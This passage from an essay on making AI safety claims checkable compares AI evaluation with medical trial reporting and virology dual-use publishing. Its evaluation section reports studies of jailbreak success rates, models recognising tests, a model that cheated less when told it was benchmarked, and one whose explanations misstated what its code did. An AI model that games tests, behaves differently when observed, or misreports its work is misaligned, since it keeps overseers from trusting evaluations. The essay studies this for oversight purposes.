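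The second case was AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 with a step-by-step description of the method but no working code. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist at Fox Chase Cancer Center who reviewed the paper, said he had repeatedly asked for the code and did not get it. Scientists could instead use a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day and excluded most potential drug molecules. Accurate predictions for such molecules were among the paper's most important claims, and outsiders most wanted to check them, but the website gave them little way to do so.

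More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter of protest. *Nature*'s editors defended the decision in an editorial that month, arguing that journals need to engage with private companies, which fund most of the world's research, and that releasing some code could be a biosecurity risk. Within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the model to academics within six months. On 11 November 2024, it published the code and offered the weights to academics on request. By then, other groups had used the published description to build similar models.

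Dunbrack's experience shows how little power a reviewer has when an editor wants the paper. But public pressure worked quickly, because thousands of biologists wanted to use AlphaFold 3. No comparable group is waiting to use a company's safety test. Biologists can also check a predicted structure against one determined in a laboratory, but no reference answer exists for whether a model is too dangerous to release.

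### Correct numbers from poor measures

Even if labs released everything, their tests could still measure the wrong thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak gets an answer. They found that researchers often compare rates that don't mean the same thing, and often don't define the rate clearly in their reports.

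In one published comparison, a jailbreak that varies how randomly a model chooses its words succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 attempts at each, while a rival method succeeded on 31% with one attempt at each. If each attempt has just a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 highly random answers to each request from a version of Llama 2, without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study reached 88% on the same model, although the two figures come from different scoring systems.

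A refusal rate has the same weakness. A model that refuses 94% of requests on the first try might have a 6% chance of answering any request each time it is asked. Someone who tried each request ten times would then get answers to 46% of them. Or the model might always answer the same 6% and never the rest, so repeating requests would get no more of them answered. A reviewer can't tell from the 94% alone which kind of model it is. Asking each of DeepSeek's 1,120 questions 392 times would mean generating about 439,000 answers, so compute does limit this check on a finished model.

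The requests used in a test can also be a poor sample of dangerous requests. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The set's creators had reported success rates above 80% in that category as evidence that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's rules. A company could also make its model look safer than it is by testing it on requests that are unusually easy to recognise and refuse.

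Errors by the scoring model can make equally safe systems look different. Let *α* be the true share of harmful answers, *t* the chance that the scorer flags a harmful answer, and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags a harmless one. The expected score is *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both give harmful answers half the time, and a scorer that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if the scorer catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones.

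In one study, two scoring systems often mistook a safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Anyone who reran the test with the same scorer would get the same wrong number. The remedy is for people to mark a sample of answers from each model and for the company to publish the scorer's error rates for each model. DeepSeek gave one overall figure for its scorer's agreement with human judgement, so readers can't tell whether the scorer was equally accurate for R1 and its rivals.

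### Models that recognise a test

A sound test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it detects the test. Recent models often recognise tests, and some have become less likely to mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A reviewer who searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested would have concluded that the model recognised tests less often than its predecessor.

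In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 could tell tests from real use when asked, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence than the same behaviour from a model that couldn't.

The newest figure comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is a lower bar than correctly identifying a test, so the 80% and 96% figures can't be read as a trend. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American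 level in a few months.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating is large.

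The post also describes how an automatic grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. At first, peralice took these flags for false alarms because the model's explanations sounded honest, but the code turned out to use slightly different numbers from the explanations. A reviewer who received the model's written answers but not the code could easily have made the same mistake and not discovered it.

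In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

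The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's extra line told the model both that it was taking a benchmark and that the benchmark measured behaviour. If a model's behaviour depends on what it infers about a test's purpose, its safety score could be too good or too bad, and a reviewer would have trouble predicting which. Reviewers could ask companies to run each test with and without a statement of its purpose and report both results, which would take little extra work.

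Outsiders could not repeat Hsu and Arnesen's main comparison, because it depends on records of how customers' agents behave. Only OpenAI has those records, and it can't publish them freely without exposing its customers. It also has an interest in finding that its models behave better in real use than in tests. So the best evidence on whether a safety test predicts real behaviour is some of the hardest for outsiders to check.

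### A claim that carries its own evidence

People can sometimes check a company's claims about its work even when the company withholds the model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. As The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), the proofs come in a form that Lean, a program for checking mathematics, can verify step by step.

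Readers can check the proofs in those papers without the model, its training data or a large budget. A proof that passes the checker is valid however someone arrived at it, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic's account of how the model found it. The meaning of a safety score, however, depends on which model produced the answers and how the company scored them.

Experts still had to judge what the theorem means for the encryption people use, because Lean can't establish that. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel from the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the main result, a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems, does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two US standards that rely on lattices. The panel also expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption. It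 could concentrate on these judgements because it did not have to question whether Anthropic had reported its result correctly.

Companies could make some parts of a safety claim checkable in a similar way, for example by providing a proof that their filtering software never passes on an answer that its classifier has marked as harmful. Tests are still needed to assess whether the classifier marks the right answers, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer that Lean could check against.

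## How medical journals handled companies that kept the data

Nobody can prove mathematically that a drug is safe either, so doctors rely on trials. Companies pay for many of these trials, and the journals that publish them usually see summary tables instead of each patient's trial data. Medical editors have judged company claims this way for decades and have tried several remedies.

### The Surgisphere papers

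In May 2020, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) each published a study of COVID-19 patients based on data from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it held records from hospitals around the world. *The Lancet*'s paper covered 96,032 patients on six continents. It reported about 30% more deaths among those who took hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were trying against the virus. *NEJM*'s paper found no extra harm from two common types of blood-pressure drug.

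Health authorities acted on *The Lancet*'s paper immediately, without having seen the records it described. The World Health Organization (WHO) stopped recruiting patients to the hydroxychloroquine part of its international trial, Britain's drug regulator asked for a pause in all such trials, and France halted trials and changed its treatment advice.

*The Lancet* keeps its reviewers' reports confidential, so outsiders don't know what the reviewers of the Surgisphere paper asked. The reviewers almost certainly did not see the patient records, because most of the paper's authors hadn't either. Marshall (2020) points out in *Fixing chains of trust in health research* that the data did not reach the three co-authors who worked with Sapan Desai, Surgisphere's founder. An expert quoted in The Hospitalist's *Could the Surgisphere Lancet and NEJM retractions debacle happen again?* says that reviewers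 would ideally see raw data but in practice do not.

Readers found the problem within days. More than 100 clinicians and scientists signed an open letter, Watson and colleagues' *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity*, with ten objections. Some were ordinary criticisms of the statistics, such as too little adjustment for how ill the patients were. Others suggested that the data could not be right:

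- The paper had more hospital deaths in Australia than the whole country had recorded in that period.
- Surgisphere's hospitals would have had to treat nearly 25% of all COVID-19 cases in Africa and record 40% of the deaths, using sophisticated electronic monitoring.
- In Australia, 49 patients took chloroquine and 50 took hydroxychloroquine, although chloroquine is hard to get there and needs special authorisation.
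- The average daily dose of hydroxychloroquine was 100 mg above the US recommendation, although two-thirds of the data came from North America.

Surgisphere replied that it had mistakenly put one Asian hospital in the Australian group. The letter's signatories took this as a reason to check the rest of the database.

The reviewers could have raised these objections too, since they required only the paper and some public facts. 1619 Education reports that *NEJM*'s editor, Eric Rubin, later said his journal should have used reviewers who knew large hospital datasets. That would probably have helped, but the number of readers also mattered. A few reviewers are unlikely to include someone who knows how many people have died in Australia, but a paper that stops trials in several countries will soon reach someone who does. Readers could also compare Surgisphere's figures with official death counts,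 whereas nobody publishes independent figures for a company's private test of an unreleased model.

### Why the audit failed

When one critic asked for the data, the lead author, Mandeep Mehra, replied that the authors could not share it because of agreements with governments and hospitals. With Desai's consent, Mehra and the two other academic authors then commissioned an independent review to establish where the records came from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analysis.

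*Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) reports that Surgisphere would not give independent reviewers the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit. The company said that doing so would break its client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The reviewers withdrew, and Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel retracted the *Lancet* paper about two weeks after it appeared. An *NEJM* paper that also used Surgisphere data was retracted because its authors could not validate the data, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (2020). The Guardian had found hospitals that supposedly supplied records to Surgisphere but had never heard of it.

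Confidentiality was a weak excuse for refusing a private review. Marshall argues that patient data can ethically be shown to a reviewer or a journal under proper safeguards. The rules that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for NeurIPS would have barred *The Lancet*'s paper from basing its main result on records withheld this completely.

The auditors never learned what was in the database, but Surgisphere's refusal to share the data was enough to get both papers retracted. The retractions depended on academic authors who did not work for Surgisphere and had their own reputations to protect. Most papers about frontier models have no such authors, and a company's own staff have little reason to retract a paper when their employer denies an auditor access.

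The editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), Richard Horton and Eric Rubin, both said that the Surgisphere papers should never have appeared but insisted that peer review was still working, according to *Surgisphere scandal* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Horton called his journal's paper "a monumental fraud". Rubin told Le Quotidien du Médecin, in *Dr Éric Rubin, rédacteur en chef du NEJM*, that his journal has no capacity to investigate. That is a fair point, but health authorities had treated publication as if someone had checked the data.

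*The Lancet* then tightened its rules. More than one author must now certify that they have accessed and verified the data, and in a partnership with a company, one of them must be an academic. Medical editors had been asking for something similar since 2001, when Davidoff and DeAngelis urged researchers in *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* to insist on contracts that gave them the raw data. The new rule would have stopped the Surgisphere paper unless the authors had lied on the form. A journal could apply it to AI companies with almost no extra work by requiring one author from outside the company who had seen the prompts, the answers and the scores.

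### Trials that journals never saw

Surgisphere was an extreme case. Selective publication, in which favourable results reach journals more often than unfavourable ones, is much more common. It is also harder for a reviewer to notice, since every published number may be true. An AI company does the same thing when it leaves worrying safety tests out of a paper.

Measuring selective publication requires a list of all the trials, including those that were never published. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list. A company that wants to sell a drug must register every trial it plans to use in its application and say in advance exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards it sends the FDA the results and the raw data, and the agency's statisticians run their own analyses.

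Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the journal articles about the same trials. The FDA called a trial positive if the drug beat a placebo on the primary outcome, the main measure the company had named beforehand. The "questionable" group includes trials that missed on the primary outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones.

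| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Journal articles covered 51 trials and presented 48 of them (94%) as positive. The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74 (51%). Nearly a quarter of the trials that looked positive in a journal had not been positive by the standard the company itself had set.

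Reviewers with the original protocols could have caught some of this misreporting. The 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA each presented a favorable result as if it were the primary outcome. Nine left out the real primary outcome, and two placed it below a more favorable result. But the other 22 of the 33 misreported trials were never written up, so reviewers had no manuscript to check.

Selective publication made the drugs look better than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The journal articles gave an overall effect size of 0.41, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. Each drug still beat placebo when the researchers combined all its trials.

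Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the bad results or journals had rejected them. The remedy depends on which happened, because a journal can change what it accepts but has little influence over what a company never submits. AI companies would have the same motive to withhold unfavorable results, but theirs would be tests that found a danger rather than drug trials that found no effect.

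### A rule that journals made together

Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies published all 15 positive trials. They openly reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

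The researchers think new registration rules played a major part, though they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough on their own. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered before they began. Registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results.

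Enforcement has been poor. Many journals that support the ICMJE's policy still publish trials that researchers registered late or never, and the US government has left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. Even so, the policy is the best evidence that journals can change what companies disclose. The journals asked for little, and a company that objected would have had trouble finding another leading journal without the rule.

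### *JAMA*'s rule of 2005

The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) alone asked for much more. From July 2005 it would not publish a company-funded trial unless an academic statistician had analysed the data independently. The journal's two top editors, DeAngelis and Fontanarosa, trace the policy to 2001 in *Impugning the Integrity of Medical Science* (2008). They explain that the statistician had to work for a university or a government research institute. If someone later suspected manipulation, the statistician's dean could investigate, whereas the journal would have had nobody to ask about a statistician employed by the company.

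Companies were rumoured to be planning a boycott. *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) counted the randomised trials in *JAMA* in the three years before and the three years after the rule, and compared them with those in *NEJM* and *The Lancet*, which had no such rule. "Industry-backed" trials include those for which a company only supplied the drug or equipment.

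| Journal | All trials, before | All trials, after | Industry-backed, before | Industry-backed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 178 | 133 | 107 | 63 |
| *NEJM* | 258 | 276 | 155 | 196 |
| *The Lancet* | 199 | 210 | 106 | 129 |

*JAMA* published 44 fewer industry-backed trials, while its count of other trials went from 71 to 70. The other two journals published 64 more industry-backed trials between them. Wager and colleagues think companies most likely sent their trials to journals with fewer requirements. If so, the rule may have made *JAMA* more reliable while doing almost nothing for medicine as a whole.

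The figures can't prove that companies stayed away. *JAMA* told the researchers that it had no acceptance rates by type of funding, so it might have received as many company trials as before and rejected more of them. Total submissions fell from 5,744 in 2005 to 5,354 in 2006, but those included every kind of article. A simple boycott also doesn't easily explain why trials funded entirely by industry fell only from 49 to 39, while those with joint funding fell from 23 to 5. Academic statisticians usually analyse jointly funded trials anyway, so the rule should have placed very little extra burden on their authors.

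This is still the closest thing to a test of the prediction that strict rules at NeurIPS would drive AI companies away. An AI company could leave even more easily than a drug company, because it wouldn't need to find another journal.

*JAMA*'s editors called on all journals to adopt the rule, and repeated the call in 2010, but no other major journal adopted it. A new editor, Howard Bauchner, dropped the rule in June 2013. According to Policy & Medicine's *JAMA drops requirement for independent statistical analysis for industry funded trials* (2013), his two main reasons were that trial reporting had improved and that, in the previous two years, the independent analyses had generally not changed the results in any meaningful way. He also noted that some people in universities and industry saw the rule as a barrier to publication.

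The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the rule can be working even when the statistician finds nothing wrong. A company that knows an outsider will analyse its data has a good reason to get the analysis right the first time, and a company with something to hide can go to another journal. *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*, a systematic review, cites the argument that independent analysis "creates a strong incentive for honest behaviour". Wager and colleagues did not compare the quality of company trials in *JAMA* with those that went elsewhere, which would have been necessary to learn whether *JAMA*'s rule had created that incentive.

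*JAMA* kept some less demanding protections. Authors must still submit the trial's protocol and statistical plan and explain any later changes, and the editors may ask for the entire dataset if they have concerns.

### What a regulator can do that a journal cannot

The FDA and *JAMA* both wanted an independent analysis of company data. The FDA gets one because a company can't sell a drug in the United States without its approval. *JAMA* could only refuse to publish papers that lacked one, and *NEJM* and *The Lancet* would still accept them. The FDA also hears about a trial before anyone knows the result, so a company can't easily hide the trial or change its stated outcome afterwards, whereas a journal first hears about a trial after the authors know the result and have decided to submit it.

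A regulator with access to data can still make mistakes. DeAngelis and Fontanarosa describe how Merck reported deaths in trials of its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) among people with Alzheimer's disease or dementia. Merck's own analysis, which counted every patient in their original group, showed significantly more deaths on the drug. Months later, the company sent the FDA an analysis based on the treatment patients actually received, which appears to have made the risk look smaller. The evidence became public only because people sued Merck.

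A regulator may also have accurate information that few other people see. For the eight older antidepressants, Turner and coauthors had to rely on paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Half of the 12 drugs had been on sale since 1996 or earlier, so doctors had prescribed them for more than a decade before anyone published the full comparison.

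Regulators have no such power over a company that isn't asking for approval. Surgisphere sold data analysis and needed no drug licence, so health authorities knew no more about its records than *The Lancet* did. Most AI companies are closer to Surgisphere's position than to Merck's. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, but these are a weaker tool than a complete list of tests drawn up before the company runs them.

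Journals have also had trouble keeping manuscripts confidential, which is relevant when companies object to confidential review. DeAngelis and Fontanarosa recount that an *NEJM* reviewer sent a confidential manuscript about the risks of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to the drug's manufacturer weeks before publication.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Turner and colleagues could count missing trials because a trial is a distinct event, with a protocol, a start date and a primary outcome. A model's safety tests are much harder to count because developers may run the same test many times during training, changing the prompts and fixing the scoring between runs. Most of these runs are ordinary engineering, and publishing them all would not be useful. But without an agreed list of the tests that matter, nobody can say what share of them a company left out.

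A drug also stays the same after its trial, so a 1980s trial of fluoxetine is still evidence about the fluoxetine that doctors prescribe today. AI companies replace their models within months and change the tests too, because new models can do things that the old tests did not cover. A company may therefore have a good reason to drop a test from its next system card, but readers can't easily tell whether it did so to hide a bad result. Unlike a drug, a model may well recognise that it is being tested.

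The comparison with medicine understates how easily outsiders can check AI safety claims. Repeating a clinical trial takes years and exposes new patients to risk, but anyone with access to a model can repeat most safety tests in a day or so. Test prompts also contain no medical records, so companies have one fewer reason to withhold them.

Registration could probably be adapted to frontier models. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues recommend Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, though few of the major medical ones did. Journal review would be too slow for most model releases, but a public registry could accept a dated plan in minutes. Before running its main tests for dangerous abilities, a company would enter the test, the scoring rule and the result that would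 count as a warning. The company could still change the test for its next model, but readers would see the change and could count the plans that never led to a published result.

In 2015 a group called COMPare audited published trials for misreported outcomes and sent its findings to the journals. *NEJM* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, and that it had little space for letters.

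## How editors handled dangerous findings in virology

Virology editors have occasionally received manuscripts detailed enough to help someone cause an epidemic. Scientists call such work dual-use research, because people do it for a good purpose but others could use the results to cause serious harm. The best-known dispute over whether to publish it began in 2011 with two papers on bird flu.

### Two papers on bird flu

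H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by early 2012 had died. The true death rate may have been lower, because doctors are less likely to test people with mild symptoms. Even so, health officials worried that the virus might evolve to spread easily from person to person.

Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) each modified a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and sent his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin and sent his to *Nature*. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and The Guardian's *Bird flu* (2012) called his virus one of the most dangerous in the world.

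Members of the US government's biosecurity board gave the journals' reviewers part of the credit for recognising the danger before publication, in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, NIH funded the experiments but did not realise the results were dual-use until the researchers submitted their manuscripts. Peer review therefore caught something the funder had missed, but the worrying result was easy to spot because it was the main finding of both papers.

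### The request to remove details

The board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), is a group of outside experts who advise the government on research that an attacker might misuse. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* recounts that eight of its members received the manuscripts by courier in October 2011, with instructions to protect them and destroy them after the review. The rest of the board soon joined them, and the review took five and a half weeks.

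On 30 November the board asked *Science* to delete details of Fouchier's methods and of the genetic changes in the virus, Bionity reported. It made a similar request about Kawaoka's paper, although Asia Research News' *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers* notes that his virus was not highly lethal. The members unanimously wanted both teams to publish their conclusions and explain the benefits of the work, but to leave out anything that would let someone repeat the experiments.

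The editors were free to refuse, and earlier editors had done so. In 2005 the board suggested changes to the text of a *Science* paper on the 1918 flu virus, and the journal published the paper without them. Its editor, Donald Kennedy, wrote that officials could advise a journal but could not order it to withhold a paper merely because they considered the findings sensitive. The same year, after a health official objected, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* delayed a paper that modelled a terrorist attack on the milk supply. The journal's publishers met government representatives, then printed the paper as they had accepted it, with a commentary. Both cases appear in the National Academy of Sciences' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*.

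In the bird flu case, both journals chose to wait. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors agreed to consider leaving out the details only if flu researchers and health officials who needed the full results could still get them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which was eventually extended to a year.

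### Why nobody could share the details selectively

Board members had expected the government to meet the editors' condition. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told WRVO (2012) that officials "led us to understand that there would be a way" to share the details with people who needed them. Officials were still looking for a way to do this when the board met again in March.

Part of the trouble, as *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concludes, was that no authority was able and willing to decide who should get the full papers. One team worked in the Netherlands with American money and submitted to an American journal, while the other worked in the United States and submitted to a British journal.

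American policy also offered no option between open publication and classification. A 1985 presidential directive says that the results of basic research should stay unrestricted unless national security requires control, in which case the government should classify them. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018), Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, another former board member, call classification impractical in this case because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

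Export law made a compromise harder still. Basic research is exempt from US export controls because scientists intend to publish it. If the government restricted the details, the research could lose that exemption, and anyone who shared them with a foreign scientist might need a licence, even if that scientist worked in the United States. Many of the health officials who most needed the details worked in countries where the virus was circulating, so the licensing rules would have applied to them.

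Holding the details in a government office would have caused another problem, because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The agency must release them unless they are classified or another exemption applies, so officials could not simply have promised to keep an unclassified file secret.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva to look for a practical solution. The group included people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read both papers in full and in redacted form. They asked who would set the criteria for access, who would run the system, and how recipients in many countries would keep the details confidential. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough.

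Some participants also doubted that redaction would protect anyone. The teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out the missing details. Redaction could also have damaged an international agreement, adopted the year before, under which countries share flu samples and receive some of the benefits of research on them. As the Congressional Research Service explains, countries that felt shut out of the results might have been less willing to send samples.

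The WHO group preferred full publication, but only after a public explanation of the research and a safety review. It accepted that a system for controlled access might be needed in future. Most of the obstacles were hard to overcome because officials were trying to create that system in a few weeks, for two finished papers that journalists worldwide were covering.

### What the revision changed

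The public debate had also made Fouchier's virus sound deadlier than it was. Many people assumed that it spread easily through the air and had the high death rate of natural bird flu. At the board's second meeting, on 29 and 30 March, members learned that the virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. By then, both authors had revised their manuscripts to add clarifications and new information.

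The board also heard unpublished findings about the virus in the wild and received a classified security briefing. It then reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's, after further scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side, and the table summarises those for Fouchier's paper.

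| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Did the paper describe a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne? | Apparently not | Apparently yes |
| Could someone misuse the paper in the near term? | Not as written | Yes |
| Would the details help officials watch for dangerous strains? | Potentially, though this needed more research | Not soon, and they might distract officials from more important changes in nature |
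| What about international cooperation? | Withholding the details could damage it | It was essential, but publication would bring little benefit soon |

The correction about lethality weakened the belief that Fouchier had made an airborne virus as deadly as the natural one, but the first row shows that a third of the voting members still thought he might have. They had read the same manuscript as the majority and discussed it with Fouchier.

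Outsiders can't tell what changed the other members' minds. The board did not say how much weight it gave each reason, and some of its evidence was classified. Members may have decided that the papers were less dangerous than they had thought, or accepted that redaction was impossible. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, had told them that the board had no authority to redact a manuscript.

One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, had voted to publish only one of the papers. He criticised the second review in a letter to NIH, as The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reported.

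*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. Fouchier needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send his revised paper to *Science*, which published it in June. The dispute delayed the papers by several months, but both appeared with their methods and data.

### The arguments for publication and restriction

Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, argued in December 2011 that the best experiments often come from little-known scientists who bring a fresh view to a problem. His comments appear in a blog post by the science writer Carl Zimmer (2011). A list of approved recipients would tend to exclude such scientists, because nobody can predict who they will be. This is a good objection to a narrow list, but a weaker one to a system in which any qualified scientist can apply.

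Supporters of publication also argued that health officials could use the details to spot worrying strains earlier and choose which vaccines to prepare. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which concluded that the journal should publish Kawaoka's paper in full. When the board reversed its position, the editor-in-chief, Philip Campbell, said the journal was "delighted", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The journal's editors also ruled out removing key details from future papers or limiting them to selected readers.

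The board originally thought governments needed to know that H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between mammals, so that they could prepare for a pandemic. The conclusions alone would be enough to warn them. The board favored restricting the methods and genetic data because it thought these details would add much less to the warning but be far more useful to an attacker.

Board members who still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in March added that health officials could do little with the details, because existing monitoring was too slow to detect a highly contagious strain before it spread, and the virus might evolve differently in nature than it had in the laboratory. Wrongly withholding a detail is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, since an editor can release the detail later but can't withdraw it once people around the world have read it.

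Harris (2016), a researcher at the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland, argued that the people who decide whether to publish dangerous findings are not neutral. Researchers need publications, and editors tend to regard restrictions as an attack on a basic principle of science. Even the biosecurity board depended on NIH for its staff and budget, and NIH had funded much of the research the board might have to criticise. Harris wanted restrictions only in very rare cases, and thought export licensing could provide an orderly way to decide who should see withheld details.

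The opponents of publication probably had the better argument about immediate benefits, since the majority also accepted that the findings' value for monitoring needed more research. But the opponents had no reliable way to achieve the safety they wanted. If specialists could reconstruct the redacted details, redaction would have mainly hindered people who followed the rules.

### How often journals flag dangerous work

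Disputes like this one are rare. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) publishes many of the leading journals in the field and screens the manuscripts it receives. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023) describe the screening in *Biorisk Management Case Study*. Software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and for the names of dangerous organisms and toxins on an official list, and people answer questions about how someone might misuse the results. Flagged manuscripts go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former members of the biosecurity board.

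The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) told the National Academy of Sciences in 2017 that manuscripts mentioning an agent covered by US dual-use policy made up 0.04% of its annual submissions. It had rejected none of them solely because of dual-use concerns. In 2023, Gordon and colleagues reported that ASM had still never rejected or redacted a paper for that reason, although it had published some with an accompanying editorial.

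These figures could mean that almost no submissions are dangerous, or that editors rarely recognise or act on the ones that are. The National Academy of Sciences saw the same two possible explanations for the biosecurity board's record of just six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. It could not say which was right, because nobody collects figures across journals on papers that editors reject or change. A list of organisms is also an imperfect filter, since it can flag a harmless paper that mentions anthrax and miss a dangerous one about an unlisted virus.

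Most journals had much less experience than ASM's. *One Study, Two Paths* describes an early random survey of life-science journals, in which 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers. Only 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. Harris cites a 2011 survey of 127 editors by David Patrone, David Resnik and Lisa Chin. Only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, and none had ever refused a paper on those grounds. Nearly three-quarters agreed that editors should consider biosecurity, but nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one.

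Policies for handling dangerous findings have since become more common in biology. Roughly half of the top life-science journals now have one, compared with 22% of the top AI journals. An AI company that submitted dangerous results would therefore be less likely than a virologist to find an editor with such a policy.

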